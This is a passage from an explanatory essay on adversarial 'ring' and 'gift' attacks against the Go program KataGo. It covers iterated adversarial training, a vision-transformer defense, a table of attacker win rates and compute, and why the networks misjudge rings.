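The second defense trains the program and its attacker in turn. Tseng and colleagues started with the 2022 version of KataGo and trained it against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved program, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of the program's training games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. With at least 16 visits, the program usually beat the attackers it had trained against, but it still lost to new ones.

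The attacker won relatively few games in rounds five, six and eight, so the defense seemed to be starting to work. But the ninth attacker then beat the programs from all three rounds, so the earlier attackers had probably failed to find the weakness. A low win rate can therefore mean either that the defense is good or that the attacker is poor.

Tseng and colleagues also tested the final program against a new attacker that had played no part in the nine rounds. The new attacker started from an early version of the original attacker that did not yet use rings, but it still found a ring attack. It won 81% of games at 512 visits after training with 5% of the compute used for the final program.

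This defense also made the program worse at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits, it lost 66% of its games to the 2022 version of KataGo it had started from. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them.

The third defense replaces KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Each layer of a convolutional network mainly combines information from neighboring points, while a single transformer layer can compare distant points, so a transformer might recognize a ring more easily. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

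The original attacker, which had never played the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After retraining, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The attacker's total training took 4.7 times as much compute as the transformer's, although the retraining alone took about 73% as much.

The table shows results from both research teams, using Tseng and colleagues' estimates of compute.

| Program attacked | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of the program's |
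|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, 2022 | ring | 10,000,000 | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
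| After nine rounds | ring, ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | ring, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | ring, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The defenses made attacks harder. The attacker won most games against the 2022 KataGo even at 10 million visits, while the best attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% at 65,536 visits. But each defended program lost more than half its games to some attacker at one or more of the search settings tested, so none of them played a minimax strategy at those settings.

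### What more search fixes

More search helped against every attack, but by very different amounts. Eight times as many visits cut the separate attacker's win rate from 81% to 4%, and more search also made the gift attack much less effective. But about 2,400 times as many visits lowered the ring attack's win rate against the 2022 KataGo only from 97% to 72%.

Search corrects a wrong estimate when it reaches the end of the game or a position that the network evaluates correctly. The gift mistake has consequences within a few moves, so a moderate search can find them. A ring may be many moves from capture, and if the network evaluates most of the positions in between incorrectly, the search keeps averaging wrong estimates. This probably explains why KataGo often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

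Even an hour per move wasn't enough to make the 2022 KataGo safe.

### Why the programs misjudge rings

The three main explanations are that self-play produces too few rings to learn from, that the network's design is unsuited to them, and that the program searches too little. The results at 10 million visits make too little search unlikely as the main cause, though it fits the gift attack and the separate attacker fairly well.

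In *Ars Technica article about go*, KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector, suggests how the first two could combine. The network may judge a group's safety by following its stones in every direction and adding up the liberties along the way. This works for a group with ends. On a ring, the count never reaches an end, so it includes the same liberties repeatedly. If a ring with four liberties is racing to capture a group with six, the ring should lose, but counting around it twice gives eight, so it seems to be winning.

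According to lightvector, such a rule would work on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. Training therefore does little to push the network toward a more complicated rule that handles rings correctly. Similarly, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved* is more than 70% confident that the main cause is a convolutional network combined with too little data.

KataGo's training on ring positions supports the idea that examples were missing. The program learned to beat the original attacker while still using a convolutional network, so that kind of network can represent the right answers in at least those positions. But the examples helped only with similar rings, and new attackers won by changing the size of the ring or the shape of the small group inside it. People see these as the same trick, and Tseng and colleagues say an amateur could defend against them almost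 every time by capturing the group inside.

The vision transformer shows that convolution isn't necessary for the weakness, but the network's design may still affect how serious it is. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues compared a convolutional network with one that also had transformer layers. They trained both on the same million games between strong human players, then had them play the original attacker from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The attacker won 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the one with transformer layers.

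That is a large improvement, but Ju and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network. KataGo had reduced the original attacker's win rate even further, to 6% without search, but retraining the attacker raised its win rate again.

The same experiment also suggests that self-play isn't the only possible cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing against an identical opponent discourages exploration. If neither copy of a program knows how to attack a ring, the program never learns of the danger, as in the stuck stone game. But Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned only from human games and still lost most games against the attacker. Large rings are rare in professional games too, so a shortage of examples would explain both cases. The comparison is inexact because the convolutional network was much smaller than KataGo's and may have lost some games by being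 weaker overall.

A combination of too few examples and poor generalization best explains the evidence. Training on more rings fixes the mistakes in those rings, but so far no network has learned a rule that holds for all rings.

### Positions that hardly ever come up

Mistakes in such rare positions are largely irrelevant to how well a program plays in ordinary use. KataGo came out in 2019, and many players, including professionals, practiced with it and used it to analyze games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited these weaknesses before their attack. Someone who uses KataGo to review normal games will rarely meet a ring that it misjudges.

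In minimax play, however, a rare weakness still matters, because the opponent chooses half the moves and can steer the game toward it. Suppose dangerous rings come up in one normal game in a thousand, and the program loses all of those games when it should have won. Its average score drops by 0.002 points per game. Against an opponent who can force such a ring in every game, it drops by 2 points, a thousand times as much. The bounds on average error for neural networks include a factor for this kind of ratio.

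Rarity also depends on what opponents know. Once the attack was public, human players began creating these positions on purpose.

### KataGo since 2024

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and the program has improved since. KataGo's training site lists over 95 million training games and strong new networks from March and April 2026. Later in 2026, the KataGo project released transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, reports much stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights.

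Neither page reports a test against ring attacks. The earlier vision transformer gives some reason to doubt that a new design is enough, but that network had about 1% as much training as the May 2024 KataGo. Games against the old attackers wouldn't settle the question either, since earlier versions of KataGo learned to beat those attackers and then lost to new ones. Someone would have to train a new attacker against the new networks. Training one against the May 2024 version took 3,671 GPU-days, including the time spent on the earlier attackers it was built on.
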